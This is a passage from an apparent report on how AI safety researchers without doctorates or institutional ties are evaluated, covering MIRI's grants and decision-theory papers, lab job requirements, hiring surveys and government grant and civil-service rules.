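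Yudkowsky gave a different reason to discount the reviewers' interest in difficulty. He expected the most useful safety ideas to have very simple cores, which a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think anyone could have found. He thought a difficult proof usually meant that MIRI was still confused. He may be right that difficulty is a poor measure of usefulness, but trivial ideas would also look easy to a reviewer, so an outsider would need other evidence to tell them from useful ones.

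### The grant and the later favorable review

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite having "strong reservations". It thought its assessment might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The foundation wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and it valued MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right goals. The grant was similar in size to what it expected to offer higher-end academic researchers, though it said MIRI's research alone didn't justify that comparison.

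Open Philanthropy had two concerns about MIRI that were unrelated to qualifications. It worried about MIRI's limited contact with mainstream academia and lack of hands-on experience with machine learning, because it thought safety research would work best alongside the latest AI research. It also thought MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had made some AI researchers more dismissive of AI safety.

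In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times as much per year as before. A main reason was that a machine learning researcher had given logical induction a "very positive review". The foundation described the reviewer as interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in machine learning. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

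Logical induction grew out of the two papers that the 2016 reviewers had liked least. *Inductive Coherence* dealt with respecting logical relationships, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 1. The paper on delayed answers dealt with learning from patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of the digits of π. The simple methods for these two tasks were incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Soares had said in 2016 that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own and that the interesting part was the relationship between them. The later review partly supports that defense and suggests that reviewing papers one at a time can undervalue a research program.

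But the support comes from one person. The foundation didn't name the reviewer or explain what the review found impressive, so others can't check the reasoning as they can with the 2016 reviews. A critic complained that the foundation had given a much shorter explanation for a grant more than seven times as large. A funder that keeps asking experts may also find an enthusiast by chance. If each of nine experts had a 10% chance of loving an unremarkable result, the chance that at least one would love it is 1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 61%. The nine are the eight outside reviewers from 2016 and the new one, and the 10% is invented. The calculation also ignores that the earlier reviewers hadn't read logical induction.

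Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant because of a favorable review alone, and that its advisers' opinions on balance still left it skeptical of MIRI's research. But the review made it more confident that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. The foundation had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

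### Two papers on one decision theory

MIRI researchers also tried to publish in academic philosophy on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a new theory and was posted as a preprint. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended the same theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Soares co-wrote both papers, and Ben Levinstein is an academic philosopher, so the comparison seems close to a test of how much an academic co-author helps.

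The theory competes with two older ones. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best results. An anonymized manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* defines them as

$$U_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s) \qquad U_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid do(a))\,u(a,s)$$

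where *a* is an act, *s* is a possible state of the world and *u* is the value of the outcome. The first formula counts everything that the act is evidence for, and the second counts only what it causes.

Evidential and causal decision theory give different answers to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box or take both it and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, evidential theory values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box and the second box always adds $1,000.

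Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. An accurate predictor must have worked out the same function in advance, so an agent who supposes that the output is "one box" should also suppose that the predictor filled the box. The theory therefore recommends taking one box here. But it ignores correlations that don't come from a shared function, so it sometimes disagrees with evidential theory as well.

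MIRI's *New paper* illustrates this with a homeowner who hears a rumor of termites, which would cost $1 million. An honest predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't. Paying is therefore evidence that the house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. If the probability of termites is *p*, people who pay when they get such a letter lose an average of (1 − *p*) × $1,000 more than people who refuse, so functional decision theory recommends refusing.

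### Why a referee criticized the first paper

Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, reviewed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision. Schwarz then published objections from his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He doesn't normally publish such reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia.

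Schwarz thinks functional decision theory is wrong, and gives the example of blackmail. Someone with a ruinous secret can keep it hidden by paying a blackmailer. The theory can recommend refusing, because a blackmailer who predicts a refusal probably won't make the threat. Schwarz considers this irrelevant to a person who has already been threatened.

An invented example shows how the two sides can agree on the facts and disagree about who does better. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and exposure would cost the victim $50,000. Blackmailers are good at predicting who would pay, so they threaten 99% of the people who would and 1% of those who wouldn't. People who would pay lose $990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $500. But among people who are threatened, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $50,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that their theory does better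 relies on the first comparison. Schwarz thinks the second is a better test of a rational choice, though he admits he can't prove it.

Schwarz says he is rarely convinced by the published papers he reads, so this disagreement wasn't his reason for opposing publication. He thinks a paper needs to make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first requirement.

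Some of Schwarz's complaints were about clarity. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to switch between asking what would happen if an agent took one box and what would happen if their theory recommended taking one box. These are different questions, because someone looking at an empty box would get nothing by taking it, whatever a theory recommends. He also noted that they didn't mention similar proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, and he thought their criticisms of the older theories were largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken.

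His most serious complaint was that the theory itself relies on supposing that a function had a different output for the same input, which is mathematically impossible. In standard logic, anything follows from an impossible premise, including both that the closed box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares gave no rule for deciding which consequences to accept, though they said this was an open problem. MIRI answers that mathematicians often reason sensibly about what would follow if a conjecture were true or false, even though one of those cases must be impossible. It concedes that nobody has worked out how to formalize such reasoning.

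Schwarz wrote that the journal rejected the paper mainly for its lack of clarity and accuracy, not because its authors were outsiders. He also noted that top philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. A referee may not notice his own bias, so his statement can't rule it out. His objections to the paper are better evidence, since anyone can check whether it discusses Gauthier or keeps two questions apart.

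### What the published paper did differently

*Cheating Death in Damascus* makes a narrower argument, concentrating on counterexamples that its authors hoped even opponents would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares's paper sets out a whole theory and its philosophical justification, and compares in detail how the three theories handle several problems.

In the case that gives the paper its title, Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. Death has already predicted where the man will go and is never wrong. The man values his life at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1. If he is 90% sure he will stay, then under causal theory staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. Fleeing looks better, but the surer he becomes that he will flee, the surer he becomes that Death is in Aleppo. On one leading version of causal theory, he settles on a 50.05%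 chance of staying, which makes the two options equally good. He may then pay $1 to flee and die anyway. Under functional decision theory, he should stay and keep the dollar.

The manuscript also discusses existing work by philosophers in much more detail. It explains how James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius defend causal theory in such cases, and it lists Gauthier among those who proposed related ideas. These passages address one of Schwarz's complaints about the other paper, though they may have been written for unrelated reasons.

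| | *Functional Decision Theory* | *Cheating Death in Damascus* |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Two MIRI researchers | An academic philosopher and a MIRI researcher |
| Main aim | Introduce and justify a whole theory | Show that both rivals fail in particular cases |
| Gauthier's related proposal | Missing, according to Schwarz | Cited |
| Reasoning from impossible premises | Left as an open problem | Left as an open problem |
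| Outcome | Rejected by the journal Schwarz refereed for | *Journal of Philosophy*, May 2020 |

Both papers had the same central gap in their theory, so that gap alone can't explain why one got into a journal. Differences in scope and scholarship probably mattered, and Levinstein may have been responsible for some of them. An academic co-author can improve a paper in ways a referee would notice without knowing who wrote it.

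His name could also have helped directly, but there is some evidence against this, because the manuscript omits its authors' names and replaces citations to earlier work on the theory with "[citations redacted]", as is usual for double-blind review. A referee could still have recognized the theory, since MIRI had discussed both papers publicly by 2017. The papers were also not independent attempts. MIRI says that *Functional Decision Theory* was shortened after several rounds of comments from philosophers, and that *Cheating Death in Damascus* came from material cut from its early drafts. The two papers made different arguments and probably had different referees, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of authorship.

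Publication in a leading journal didn't settle the philosophical dispute. In 2019, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reported that many people in the rationalist community around LessWrong took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not. Kocurek, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, later took up the problem of impossible premises in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He traces the problem to both the journal article and the 2018 version of Yudkowsky and Soares's preprint. Academic philosophers were therefore discussing the preprint, though it is unclear whether any journal has since published it.

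## Whether employers require a doctorate

Some employers list a doctorate in their job advertisements, though none of the outside reviewers of MIRI's papers mentioned the lack of one. Universities require a doctorate for nearly all jobs leading research. AI companies and safety nonprofits usually accept experience instead, and people who hire for them say they rely more on the opinion of someone they trust than on qualifications.

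### What universities ask for

Anyone who wants to be a professor will "definitely need a PhD", according to the 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety technical research*. In mathematical work on AI safety, a doctorate is fairly common among researchers at companies and, according to the guide, close to essential for academics. Postdoctoral jobs require a completed doctorate, and the job board Rise has listed one in AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College.

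People without doctorates do a lot of the research at universities, as doctoral students and research assistants, but usually under a professor. Someone like Bloom, who runs a project at the UK AI Security Institute, could probably work on a university project but would have trouble getting a post that let him run one.

### What companies and nonprofits ask for

Google DeepMind advertises separately for scientists and engineers, and its requirements for scientists vary widely. *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness* required a doctorate and a strong record of papers at leading conferences, with no stated option to substitute experience. Applicants for *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) could substitute "equivalent practical experience" for the doctorate, but they still needed six years of work in machine learning and at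 least one published paper. For *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026), a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience was enough.

That last post was still closed to most people because applicants needed to have worked in "a frontier AI research and development environment", which few places outside the leading companies can offer. Many people with a new PhD would fall short, as would Byrnes when he was an independent researcher, but an engineer from a rival company might qualify without a doctorate. Requiring this kind of past affiliation could exclude independent researchers more effectively than requiring a degree would.

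Google DeepMind asks for less formal education from engineers. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) required a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and three years in software or machine learning. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) had a similar minimum for education, but the company preferred applicants with a master's or a PhD.

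The difference between the two titles may matter less in practice. In a recruitment post, Google DeepMind's main AGI safety team wrote that it is not looking for a single "type" of person and thinks of everyone as a "member of technical staff". In an older forum discussion, some people recalled engineers at the company who had found it hard to lead projects. A member of the safety team replied that two engineers were leading projects at the time. He also argued that people with PhDs are usually better at leading research, so they would hold most of the leading roles even if the company considered only ability. Nobody in the discussion had data that could settle this.

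Anthropic and OpenAI each often use one advertisement to recruit both scientists and engineers. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* says candidates don't need "formal certifications or education credentials", but also requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The two statements are compatible only because experience can replace the degree. A newer version, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), accepts any equivalent mix of education, training and experience. Anthropic's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* (2025), however, lists a master's or a PhD, or equivalent experience, among the signs of a good fit. Both teams run experiments on language models, so the difference may only reflect who wrote the text.

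OpenAI's requirements differ just as much from team to team. For *Researcher, Alignment*, it looks for a PhD or equivalent research experience. For *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, it wants a PhD "or other degree", plus at least two years in AI safety and four in research engineering. For *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a senior post, it describes a degree as "nice to have but not required" and accepts publications, open-source projects or important internal work as a track record. The listing for *Researcher, Alignment Science* doesn't mention degrees, but counts success in programming or mathematics contests in an applicant's favor.

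Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, doesn't insist on a PhD, though Gleave may think more people should do one. In its *Research Scientist* advertisement, FAR.AI lists a PhD or several years of research experience, and in another copy it adds that it is "excited by unconventional backgrounds".

| What the employer wants | Scientist or researcher | Scientist and engineer combined | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
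| A doctorate, with no substitute | Google DeepMind (multimodal alignment) | | |
| A doctorate or equivalent experience | Google DeepMind (post-training), FAR.AI | OpenAI (alignment), Anthropic (finetuning, where a master's also counts) | |
| A doctorate or another degree | OpenAI (risk mitigations) | | |
| Ideally a doctorate, but not necessarily | OpenAI (misalignment) | | Google DeepMind (safety mitigations) |
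| No doctorate mentioned | Google DeepMind (loss of control) | Anthropic (alignment science), OpenAI (alignment science) | Google DeepMind (AGI safety) |

Only one of these twelve posts requires a doctorate without offering an alternative. The posts aren't a random sample, and some of the advertisements are undated. The advertisements also show whom an employer will consider, not whom it hires. An employer that accepts "equivalent experience" still decides what is equivalent, and it could interview mostly people with doctorates while following its stated requirements.

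Two other nonprofits say little about degrees. Redwood Research looks for applicants with an interest in AI safety, good communication and, for technical jobs, experience with machine learning and software. METR has merged its applications for engineers and scientists into one.

Like Gleave, 80,000 Hours reports that most research leads have a doctorate. It adds that people can also become leads by starting in a more junior role, and that the boundary between the two roles is blurring at some large companies. A newcomer without a doctorate may therefore find it easier to get hired than to get promoted, but no one seems to have tracked careers closely enough to check.

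### Why employers rely on people they know

Job advertisements don't show how employers choose between candidates who meet the requirements. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they look for. They worked at AI companies, safety nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose these organizations using its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews were about technical research, so the findings on policy jobs are based on fewer interviews.

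MATS found that the strongest evidence for a candidate was that the employer had worked with them or that a trusted colleague with an established reputation strongly endorsed them. This counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS calls such a colleague a "calibrated reference", meaning someone whose past judgments of researchers the employer knows and trusts. Employers gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". An adviser's letter may therefore help a candidate with a doctorate less than the candidate expects, unless the adviser is well known in AI safety.

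MATS attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so an organization may have enough money for another junior researcher but nobody to supervise them. It then looks for people who can set their own direction and be useful immediately. It also becomes very afraid of hiring the wrong person, who would take up a senior colleague's time as well as a salary.

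A hypothetical example shows how a shortage of supervisors can keep employers from hiring strangers. Suppose a senior researcher can supervise two people. Applicants with a trusted reference have an 86% chance of being capable, and strangers have a 50% chance. Hiring two referred applicants yields 1.7 capable researchers on average, while hiring two strangers yields one. An employer with enough referred applicants will therefore hire no strangers, even though half of them are capable. With enough supervisors, the employer would run out of referred applicants and hire strangers too, as long as a 50% chance justified the salary.

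Some larger organizations told MATS that they could have managed more people but that internal headcount rules stopped them. AI companies also distinguish between research on new safety methods and the work of building those methods into products without making the products worse at other things, such as coding. They fill many of the product jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's software, so outsiders are at a disadvantage for those jobs whether or not they have a doctorate.

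These are employers' own accounts of how they hire, and their actual decisions may differ. MATS presents a summary of impressions and doesn't report how many of the 23 people ranked references first. MATS, which concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, also has an interest in the result because its mentors write such references. Nobody has run an experiment in which employers receive otherwise identical applications with and without a doctorate or a reference.

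Still, at least one employer, the nonprofit METR, pays for recommendations. Its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* listing offers $21,000 for a successful referral. The bonus gives people a strong reason to think of someone they already know, though it doesn't show that METR judges referred candidates more leniently.

### What a stranger can show

Employers gave more encouraging advice in another survey from 2025, in which Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours heard from 38 people who run organizations working on AI safety. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the respondents strongly emphasized doing work in public. They wanted to see projects, blog posts, comments, videos and useful tools, because these show whether someone can do the work and is energetic and reasonable. A person can produce all of these without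 a doctorate or an institution.

Several respondents also told Barnes that one to three years of relevant experience and a short course or fellowship on AI could be enough to get hired. They excluded technical AI research from this advice, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the extreme selectivity described in the MATS interviews. Barnes was writing a newsletter for job hunters and doesn't say how many respondents gave each answer, so the survey is more useful as a list of things employers like than as a ranking of them.

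For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, interviewed hiring managers at more than ten safety organizations. They wanted people who could work independently from the start and had shown it through years of employment or "a few impressive projects". The standard for research leads was much higher: recognized expertise, publications and a strong professional network. BlueDot also says that employers see its own course as a strong sign of motivation, though it has an interest in promoting the course.

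Some employers have described specifically what they look for. 80,000 Hours quotes a Google DeepMind team as saying it would probably interview an engineering applicant who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, within a few weeks, write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory, was open to people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment.

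These tests are fairer to outsiders than a degree requirement, but a few hundred hours is two months or more of full-time work, often without pay. They also date from a time when adding a feature to a large library was good evidence that someone could program. MATS reports that teams are moving toward AI agents that build entire features on their own, so the same contribution is now weaker evidence of the submitter's skill. Employers may need to watch applicants work or ask someone who has.

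### How AI tools are changing the jobs

When MATS conducted 31 similar interviews in early 2024, employers mostly wanted "iterators", MATS's term for people who quickly run experiments on an established line of research. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues wrote that iterators were fairly easy to identify from a CV. If two researchers had spent equally long in academia and produced work of equal quality, the one with more papers or more contributions to shared code was the better iterator. A timed programming test could also separate candidates. Nearly all iterators had already proved themselves in another field, often as engineers.

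Few employers in 2024 wanted "connectors", who develop new research directions by linking theory with experiments. One interviewee complained about "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. According to yams and colleagues, some people thought that intelligence tests or programming scores could identify good connectors, but most of those who discussed the question trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. A self-taught theorist who doesn't know any experts can't easily arrange these conversations.

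Demand may be shifting toward connectors, who are harder to assess. Technical organizations still preferred iterators in late 2025, but most of those MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI does more of the routine experimental work. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-generated code that someone later has to rewrite, while experienced engineers can spot the problems and correct them. MATS concludes that automation may raise the standard for human researchers.

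The loss of junior technical jobs could hurt people without doctorates, because those jobs are one of the main ways to gain the experience that employers accept in place of a PhD. Doctoral programs might then be among the few places left that pay beginners to learn research, though only those who are admitted. More supervisors would help people without doctorates, because more organizations could train newcomers.

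All of this is a forecast, and MATS's earlier forecasts provide little reassurance. According to yams and colleagues, the people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked, but that the findings seemed right in direction.

### Whether references reward merit

An employer can plausibly learn more from references than from a diploma. A mentor who has worked with someone for three months knows whether they notice their own mistakes, explain results clearly and keep going without instructions. A diploma shows that examiners accepted a thesis, possibly in an unrelated field. If merit means ability to do the job, an employer who trusts a careful mentor over a diploma follows the merit norm more closely than one who filters by degree.

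But even if everyone an employer hires through references is excellent, equally good people may never be considered. To get a reference, a person must have worked with someone employers know, and such people are scarce for the same reason supervisors are. Respondents to Barnes recommended going to events and getting to know people, especially in Washington, which is easier for a graduate who lives nearby than for someone who can't afford the travel or get a visa.

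Employers also can't fully check whether a reference is reliable. They see how a mentor's favorites perform when they hire some of them, but they seldom learn what became of the people the mentor was lukewarm about. A mentor who consistently underrates quiet researchers could therefore keep an excellent reputation for judging talent. And if mentors want their fellows to find jobs, their praise may become as inflated as the professors'.

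A doctorate is cruder evidence than a mentor's reference, but an employer in any country can verify it without knowing the adviser. This makes it more useful to employers outside the field, such as a government department with no contacts in AI safety.

Doctorates aren't open to everyone, either. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top 20 machine learning program probably takes something like a workshop paper as first author and a major conference paper as third author. Applicants also need references, probably from academics in the field, and may have to work as a research assistant for a year or two to get them. People already at a top university can approach the researchers there. Requiring a doctorate would therefore still favor people with access to established researchers, but several years earlier in their careers.

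Employers have suggested that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation of their research taste (the ability to choose promising problems), speed, communication and independence, so that employers could compare candidates from different mentors. Some organizations told MATS that three months is too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others would prefer four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

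Some nonprofits test applicants directly. FAR.AI uses a 72-minute programming test, two interviews and a paid trial of up to a week. METR may set a coding test and take-home tasks before a trial of about two days. It pays for the work tests, the trial and any travel. A trial gives an employer the same kind of evidence about a stranger that a reference would, though a few days reveal much less than months of working together. Senior staff have to spend time judging each trial, so an organization short of supervisors can offer only a few and must still decide whom to invite.

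## How governments judge researchers without academic credentials

Governments fund researchers, employ them, take their advice and decide whether they can immigrate. American, British and European rules rarely require a doctorate, and those that mention one often accept experience instead, even though officials can seldom check technical work themselves. Governments are much stricter about a researcher's institution, particularly when they give out money.

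### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. President Biden had recently set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and it was going to pay outside groups for research. The six called findings in AI safety "often self-referential" (office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They thought these findings lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism. They also noted that safety researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and they expected NIST to hold these researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal research money.

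The lawmakers were unhappy with NIST too. According to a news story from that month, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff told committee staff on 2 November that the agency planned to give grants to two outside groups without apparent competition. NIST didn't mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or a congressional briefing on 11 December. Two unnamed people in the field said that one of the groups was RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. The committee would neither confirm nor deny this.

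The six lawmakers don't mention degrees. They object to organizations that hide behind secrecy, make claims without evidence or rely on work that hasn't gone through robust review. Their examples include work from Microsoft and RAND, which both employ many people with doctorates. They cited a RAND report on the biosecurity risks of advanced AI models as research that hadn't been through academic peer review. By this standard, a conference paper by someone like Bloom would rank above an unreviewed report by professors. Much of the early alignment work on forums would do badly because it lacked outside review, not because of who wrote it.

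RAND rejected the criticism, saying the committee had misrepresented the report, which had gone through RAND's usual peer review, according to an updated copy of the story, Techno Artists News' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). RAND still states in its publications, including *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), that all its research reports undergo rigorous peer review.

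Both sides may be right, because they seem to mean different things by peer review. A journal's editor is independent of the author's employer, whereas RAND runs the review and publishes the report itself. Its reviewers may well be more careful than overworked conference reviewers, but outsiders have to trust RAND to choose them well and listen to them.

NIST told reporters that it was exploring ways to hold a competition and that "no determinations have been made". It wouldn't say whether it had planned to work with RAND. Two months later, in a wider argument about what NIST should measure, Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the letter to support its claim that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity.

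The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI has since published a comparison of the Chinese AI DeepSeek with leading American models. MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, one of the six who signed the letter, called CAISI's evaluation of AI models "essential" and announced a bill to make the center permanent. He evidently supports government testing of AI, so his 2023 complaint was probably about how NIST chose and checked outside research.

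### Public grants and the need for a host

Private donors could pay Bloom while he worked alone, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of basic research, can't fund researchers that way. Under the eligibility rules in NSF's *Chapter I*, unaffiliated individuals "are not eligible to receive direct funding support". The reason is administrative, because anyone who receives federal money must follow detailed rules on costs and audits, and NSF wants to know that the recipient can comply. It strongly encourages people working alone to affiliate with an organization that can comply.

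A doctorate alone doesn't exempt anyone from this rule. Byrnes couldn't have applied on his own in 2021 despite his physics PhD. NSF makes one exception, for applicants to its postdoctoral fellowships, who must have a doctorate or be about to get one.

NSF also accepts proposals from American nonprofits directly associated with research or education, such as independent laboratories, so applicants don't need a university post. A researcher at FAR.AI or Redwood Research could presumably apply through their employer, with or without a degree. Someone at Anthropic would find it harder, because NSF funds unsolicited proposals from companies only in certain cases, such as when a project is of special national concern or especially meritorious. NSF discourages graduate students from submitting research proposals and suggests that they work as assistants to professors.

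Reviewers can still mark down an eligible applicant for lacking a doctorate, because every full NSF proposal describes the qualifications of the investigator and the organization. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

Some of this may soon change. NSF is replacing its guide with guidance that should take effect in early 2027 (NSF 2026). The White House budget office has also proposed giving political appointees the final say on federal grants. Physics Today (2026) reports that peer review could continue under the proposal, but only as advice that the appointees aren't supposed to follow routinely. The proposal would weaken the kind of vetting that the House members wanted for safety research. It wouldn't help people without institutions, who still couldn't apply.

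The UK AI Security Institute has been more flexible in at least one program. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with other governments, companies and philanthropists, which offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. The institute's official listing, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed applications from everyone, including people just beginning to explore the subject, and then defined which institutions were eligible.

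The AI Security Institute gave applicants mixed answers about whether they needed an affiliation. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the answers first published in July say that applicants must have one, defined as an employment contract with the host organization for the whole grant. But in answers added after a webinar in August, the institute wrote that independent researchers were "welcome to apply" and would usually be paired with an organization to receive and manage the money. It also said it had no preference between large teams and a single independent researcher. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, also from the institute, lists "independent researcher" alongside academic teams and start-ups as a status that could affect a funding package.

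The two sets of answers are consistent if an independent researcher applies first and the institute finds a host afterwards. At NSF the order is reversed, and a researcher has to persuade an organization before the agency will consider the idea. Applying first would help someone with a good proposal and few contacts. However, the institute promised only to match people with hosts case by case, and it didn't say whether the host would have to employ them.

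Doctoral students could join a project but could lead one only if their university employed them. British universities typically don't employ their doctoral students, so a student there had to name an employed colleague as lead, while a person with no university affiliation could apply and wait for a host. In countries where universities hire doctoral students as staff, students could lead projects themselves.

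When someone asked what research credentials applicants needed, the institute said it looked for relevant expertise and evidence of successfully delivering work in the field, and that approval was less likely without that evidence. It didn't mention a degree. It also refused to pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. So the invitation to people just starting out was probably aimed at experienced researchers from other fields.

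The institute's payment schedule was another obstacle for people working alone. It normally paid monthly in arrears, after the researcher had reported on progress. On a six-month grant of £50,000, a researcher would have to cover about £8,300 of salary and other costs before the first payment. A university can wait for the money, but a person without savings would need a host willing to pay them in the meantime. The institute would consider making one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

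Researchers could also take part less visibly, as collaborators. Collaborators didn't need any affiliation with the host and could be individual consultants, whom the host paid out of the grant. A researcher without a doctorate or an institution could therefore do much of the work on a government-funded project, though somebody else would lead it. The host bore the risk of choosing collaborators, so it had a reason to prefer people it already knew.

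| | Person with no institution | Nonprofit employee | Company employee | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, standard grants | Not eligible | Eligible through many US research nonprofits | Sometimes eligible | Not an eligibility rule |
| UK Challenge Fund | Not among those invited | Eligible | Not among those invited | Not mentioned |
| UK Alignment Project | Could apply, usually with a host found later | Eligible | Eligible with some of the funders | Not required |

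The AI Security Institute's smaller program, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers based at eligible universities and nonprofits, according to the institute's *Grants*. The institute has therefore been willing to consider independent researchers, but not in every program.

The first round of the Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5%, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Assessors looked at relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. The three projects the institute chose to describe came from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and from professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. An institute announcing its grants would naturally pick famous names, so these three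 are poor evidence about the other 57. The published totals count institutions and don't separate out independent applicants, so it's unclear from them whether any independent applicants received funding.

The AI Security Institute first said that applications for a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open in the summer. It now says on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026 but expects to offer more "academic grant programs". If those follow the Challenge Fund's rules, the route for independent researchers will have been open for about six weeks.

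### Civil service jobs

When a government hires a researcher directly, the job provides an institutional affiliation, so the remaining obstacle is the lack of a degree. US law has long barred minimum education requirements for most competitive federal jobs, but it exempts scientific, technical and professional posts whose duties can't be performed without a certain education. That exemption could cover much of the research at a body like CAISI.

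Whether an applicant needs a degree depends on the job's official category. In 2025 the federal standard for computer scientists required a bachelor's degree with at least 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computer science, and experience couldn't replace the degree. Data scientists could qualify through a mix of education and experience, and IT specialists through experience alone. Olah, who has no degree, couldn't have become a federal computer scientist, but he could have applied to be an IT specialist. A physicist like Byrnes might have had to check whether his coursework met the 30-hour requirement.

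None of these three standards requires a doctorate. A PhD can qualify someone for a higher starting grade than a bachelor's degree would, but so can relevant work experience. The Chance to Compete Act of 2024, a law on skills-based hiring, pushes agencies to test what applicants can do and rely less on self-ratings. This should help people with unusual backgrounds where a bachelor's degree isn't compulsory, but not applicants whom an agency has already rejected for lacking one.

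British law is closer to the merit norm. It requires the civil service to select people on merit through fair and open competition. It sets no general degree requirement, though departments can ask for qualifications for particular posts. The AI Security Institute, which describes itself as built to operate like a startup within government, says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff. It advertises that they include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, so it evidently thinks past affiliations will impress applicants.

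Bloom's appointment shows that the institute will put someone without a doctorate in charge of a research team, but not how often it does so. He also had an unusually strong record by then, so his case offers little encouragement to applicants with neither a doctorate nor a comparable record.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act created a panel of 60 independent scientists to help the European Commission enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Members can warn officials about a model that may pose risks across the Union, and they advise on how to test models and which ones need stricter treatment. A regulation adopted by the Commission requires it to appoint members by objective criteria after a public call.

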